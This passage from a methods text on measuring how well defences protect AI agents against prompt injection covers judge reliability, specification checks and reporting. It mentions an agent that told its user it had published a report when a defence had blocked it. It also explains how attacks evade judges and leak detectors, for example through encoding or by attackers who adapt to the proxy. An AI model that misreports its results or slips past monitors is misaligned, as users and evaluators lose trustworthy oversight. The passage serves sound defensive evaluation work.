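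Dropping the unresolved runs gives a success rate of 90/140, or 64%, which is correct only if those runs succeeded as often as the others. If the benign success rate is 90% with every result known, success falls by 15 to 45 percentage points. This range accounts only for the missing results, and sampling error widens it.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, ran into this problem while testing defences for a coding agent. One set of runs included 180 with an attack and 120 without. They later recomputed the results from saved files for all the benign runs, but could not do this for 60 of the attacked ones because the original checks for those runs had looked for a file outside the saved workspace. This left a third of the attacked runs unresolved, so the upper and lower limits on their success rate are 33 percentage points apart.

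All 60 missing results came from the six tasks in which the attack targeted a protected file, so dropping them would have removed an entire type of attack from the success rate. The original log recorded all 60 as failures. Singh and Srinivasa repaired the check and reran the same tasks, and this time between 8 and 32 of the 60 succeeded. (The range is wide because 24 runs failed by reaching the step limit, and the published counts don't break these down by type of attack.) The new runs can't establish the outcomes of the original runs, but they make it hard to believe that all 60 failed.

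Missing verdicts can also depend on the agent's behaviour. In a later experiment, the defence included a judge model that reviewed only the tool calls a scanner had flagged as suspicious. The judge returned no usable verdict in 12 attacked runs, which Singh and Srinivasa left unscored. Replaying the judge's inputs suggested that it had reached its 256-token limit before finishing. With one defence, 8 attack runs were scored, of which 4 caused harm, and another 4 were unscored, so the harm rate across that defence's 12 attack runs is between 33% and 67%. The scored runs alone give a rate of 50%, but they are not a random sample, because a run could go unscored only if the scanner flagged one of the agent's tool calls.

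### Using a judge model instead

The main alternative to a behavioural proxy is a judge model that reads each trajectory and decides whether the task succeeded. A judge can detect a wrong payee that a step count would not reveal, and the evaluator can run it on all 2,000 trajectories. Its reliability varies a great deal between tasks.

In *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, a judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of the criteria in 100 runs. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.89. Agreement was lower in *OpenComputer* (2026), where a judge matched the human verdict on 95 of 120 desktop tasks and programmed checks of the final state matched it on 113. The judge did worst where success depended on terminal output or intermediate files that were not all visible on the screen. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts typical agreement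 with experts at about 70% for a simple judge prompt and 90% for a judge that works as an agent, and recommends auditing both kinds against human-labelled runs.

An attacked run is also harder to judge because the trajectory may contain false statements about what happened. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a defence blocked four attempts to publish a report, and each time the agent told the user that it had succeeded. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling*, tested how judges respond to such claims. They edited trajectories from 800 attack tasks without changing what the agent had done. In one version they added a sentence claiming that the agent had completed the task safely and successfully. In others they added the opposite claim, shortened the trajectory or removed the agent's reasoning.

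One judge read the trajectory and supporting files in a prompt, and the other was an agent that could inspect a restored copy of the environment. The figures show how often each changed its verdict on whether the task was complete and whether the attack had succeeded.

| Change to the trajectory | Prompted judge: task / attack | Agent judge: task / attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added claim of safe success | 16.0% / 10.1% | 13.9% / 15.9% |
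| Added claim of failure or unsafe behaviour | 17.5% / 10.5% | 16.1% / 16.8% |
| Shortened | 21.5% / 11.9% | 17.9% / 21.5% |
| Reasoning removed | 16.6% / 12.0% | 13.6% / 16.4% |

After the claim of success was added, the prompted judge's completion rate fell slightly, from 42.4% to 40.0%, and the agent judge's fell from 54.6% to 50.9%. These results don't support the conclusion that the judges believed the claim. Removing the reasoning changed about as many verdicts as adding the claim. Much of the instability may come from judges giving different answers on different occasions, but the table has no repeat verdicts on unchanged trajectories to show how often that happens. Whatever the cause, the instability is a practical problem for evaluators, because each judge gave a different answer about the task in roughly one run in seven after a change that should not have mattered.

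Fu and colleagues' alternative is to write *specifications*, logical conditions on the tool calls and the state of the environment, which a program then checks. They use linear temporal logic, where F means "at some point" and G means "always". A specification for the invoice task could be

F(pay ∧ payee = supplier) ∧ G(pay → payee = supplier)

In words, the agent pays the supplier at some point and never pays anyone else. A full version would also specify the amount and forbid a second payment.

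The verdicts of these checks changed in 0% of cases under all four alterations. This follows from the design, because the checks use only recorded events and states, which the alterations didn't change. The result shows that the specifications are consistent but doesn't establish that they are correct. An AI agent drafted the 956 specifications for task completion, and the researchers had to revise 128 of them, mostly for being too strict. Writing a specification also requires knowing what counts as success, so open-ended work may still need a judge.

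*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, reports that a judge marked 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while rule-based checks marked 15.4%. The judge marked only 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's runs as compromised, yet the model's task success fell by 22.4 points, from 75.0% to 52.6%. Such a large fall is probably real, but the measured size is reliable only if the judge is equally accurate with and without the attack. An evaluator can test this by checking the judge's verdicts on a random sample of runs from each condition.

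Random samples contain few borderline cases, so it helps to construct some. *AgentSynth* (2025) describes a test that starts from runs that humans have confirmed as successes. Some versions are then given a small but fatal flaw, such as a file saved under almost the right name, and others a harmless change, such as a resized window. For invoices, a fatal flaw would be swapping two digits of the account number, and a harmless change would be using a different but acceptable reference line. A good judge or proxy should change its verdict only when the flaw is fatal.

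### Errors in the reference itself

Human labels and programmed checks also contain errors. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that human annotators of the AgentRewardBench dataset had labelled successful, and found that 8 had failed. In one of the 8, the task was to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose a phone screenshot. The 30 runs came from the best-looking successes, so the 27% error rate may not apply to the whole dataset.

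Programmed checks fail in less obvious ways. One of Singh and Srinivasa's tasks was to add a note to a status file, and the check passed if the file was not empty. The file already had a heading, so the check would have passed even if the agent had done nothing. In their protected-file tasks, the repaired check passed only if the agent had changed the file the defence was supposed to protect, so a working defence could be recorded as a failed task. Cao and colleagues found customer-service tasks in τ-bench that left out legitimate ways of helping the user. The simulated user also sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could carry out the action. A few of those runs were counted as successes by accident.

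Prediction-powered inference corrects a proxy towards the reference results, so any errors in those results carry over into the estimate. If a sample of 100 pairs contains 10 real disruptions and the check wrongly fails 5% of correct adversarial runs, the 90 unharmed pairs will add four or five false disruptions, inflating the count by almost half. Having a second person repeat some of the checks, on both successes and failures, gives a rough idea of how often they are wrong.

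### New attacks and attackers who adapt

A proxy or judge that does well on one kind of attack may fail on the next. The surrogate criteria discussed earlier give a theoretical reason for this, and Fu and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. These are the attack success rates that their three methods reported for the same agent:

| Attack | Prompted judge | Agent judge | Specifications |
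|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a tool's output | 66.5% | 62.0% | 66.5% |
| Instruction in a tool's description | 85.0% | 67.5% | 89.5% |
| Code hidden in a skill | 36.5% | 56.5% | 81.5% |
| Code hidden in a tool | 92.5% | 10.0% | 99.0% |

An evaluator who had validated the agent judge on the first row would have trusted it, and it would then have missed nearly all the attacks in the last row. Specifications have the same weakness when they have too little information to check. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues removed all information about the environment and left only the tool calls, which is the kind of log an evaluator of behaviour often has. The measured success rate of instructions in a tool's output stayed at 90.0%, but the rate fell from 94.5% to 7.0% for code hidden in a skill and from 100% to zero for code hidden in a tool.

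Small changes to an attack can also cause a proxy to miss failures. Singh and Srinivasa detected leaks by searching outgoing messages for a secret string. In their 410 main runs, a broader search that included common encodings of the secret found no additional harmful runs. They then tested an attack that told the agent to encode the entire file containing the secret. Even the broader search missed three of the eight leaks, because the secret's encoding depended on its position in the file.

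As a precaution, the evaluator can hold back one type of attack at a time, set the proxy's threshold using all the others, and then measure false alarms and misses on the one left out. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 70% whenever the held-back attack involves false data, readers can expect a similar miss rate on the next attack of that kind. This check can't cover types of attack that nobody has thought of.

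Checking the proxy against known results also can't cover an attacker who adapts to the proxy. Suppose the proxy misses 20% of the disruptions caused by existing attacks. An attacker who can run the proxy will discard the attacks it flags and keep the rest. The proxy's miss rate on the remaining attacks will then be close to 100%, even though neither the proxy nor the agent has changed. Attackers can also improve their attacks. Fu and colleagues kept the attackers' goals fixed and repeatedly rewrote the attacks against GLM-5.2, a fairly resistant model, and success rose substantially for three of the four types.

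Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test, however long, can rule out an attacker who waits until the system has passed before intervening. The evaluator therefore needs to keep checking a random sample of outcomes once the agent is in use, and to give a new validation sample to anyone who wants to apply the proxy to a new attack.

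### What to report

The entries below continue the invented invoice example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 tasks with one benign and one adversarial run each, same agent version, valid tasks and confirmed exposure |
| Proxy | Changed payment details or a missing vendor check, with the rule fixed before the adversarial runs |
| Checked sample | 100 pairs drawn at random; the checker saw neither the flags nor which run was attacked |
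| Counts | 14 correct flags, 14 false alarms, 4 misses, 68 correctly unflagged |
| Breakdown by attack | Misses: 0 of 12 for hostile links, 4 of 6 for false tool data |
| Opposite changes | 5 pairs succeeded only under attack |
| Unresolved results | None in the checked sample; otherwise, the lowest and highest possible rates |
| Estimate | 19% of pairs disrupted, 95% interval 12–26%, with a weight of 0.5 on the proxy |
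| Accuracy of the check | A second person repeated 30 checks and disagreed on 1 |
| Not covered | Attacks through stored memory, and attackers who can test against the proxy |

The four counts are more useful than a single accuracy figure because readers can apply them to their own circumstances. In this sample, the attack disrupted 18% of tasks and half of the flags were right. A reader who expects a similar attack to disrupt 2% of tasks can calculate from the same counts that only about 9% of flags would be right.
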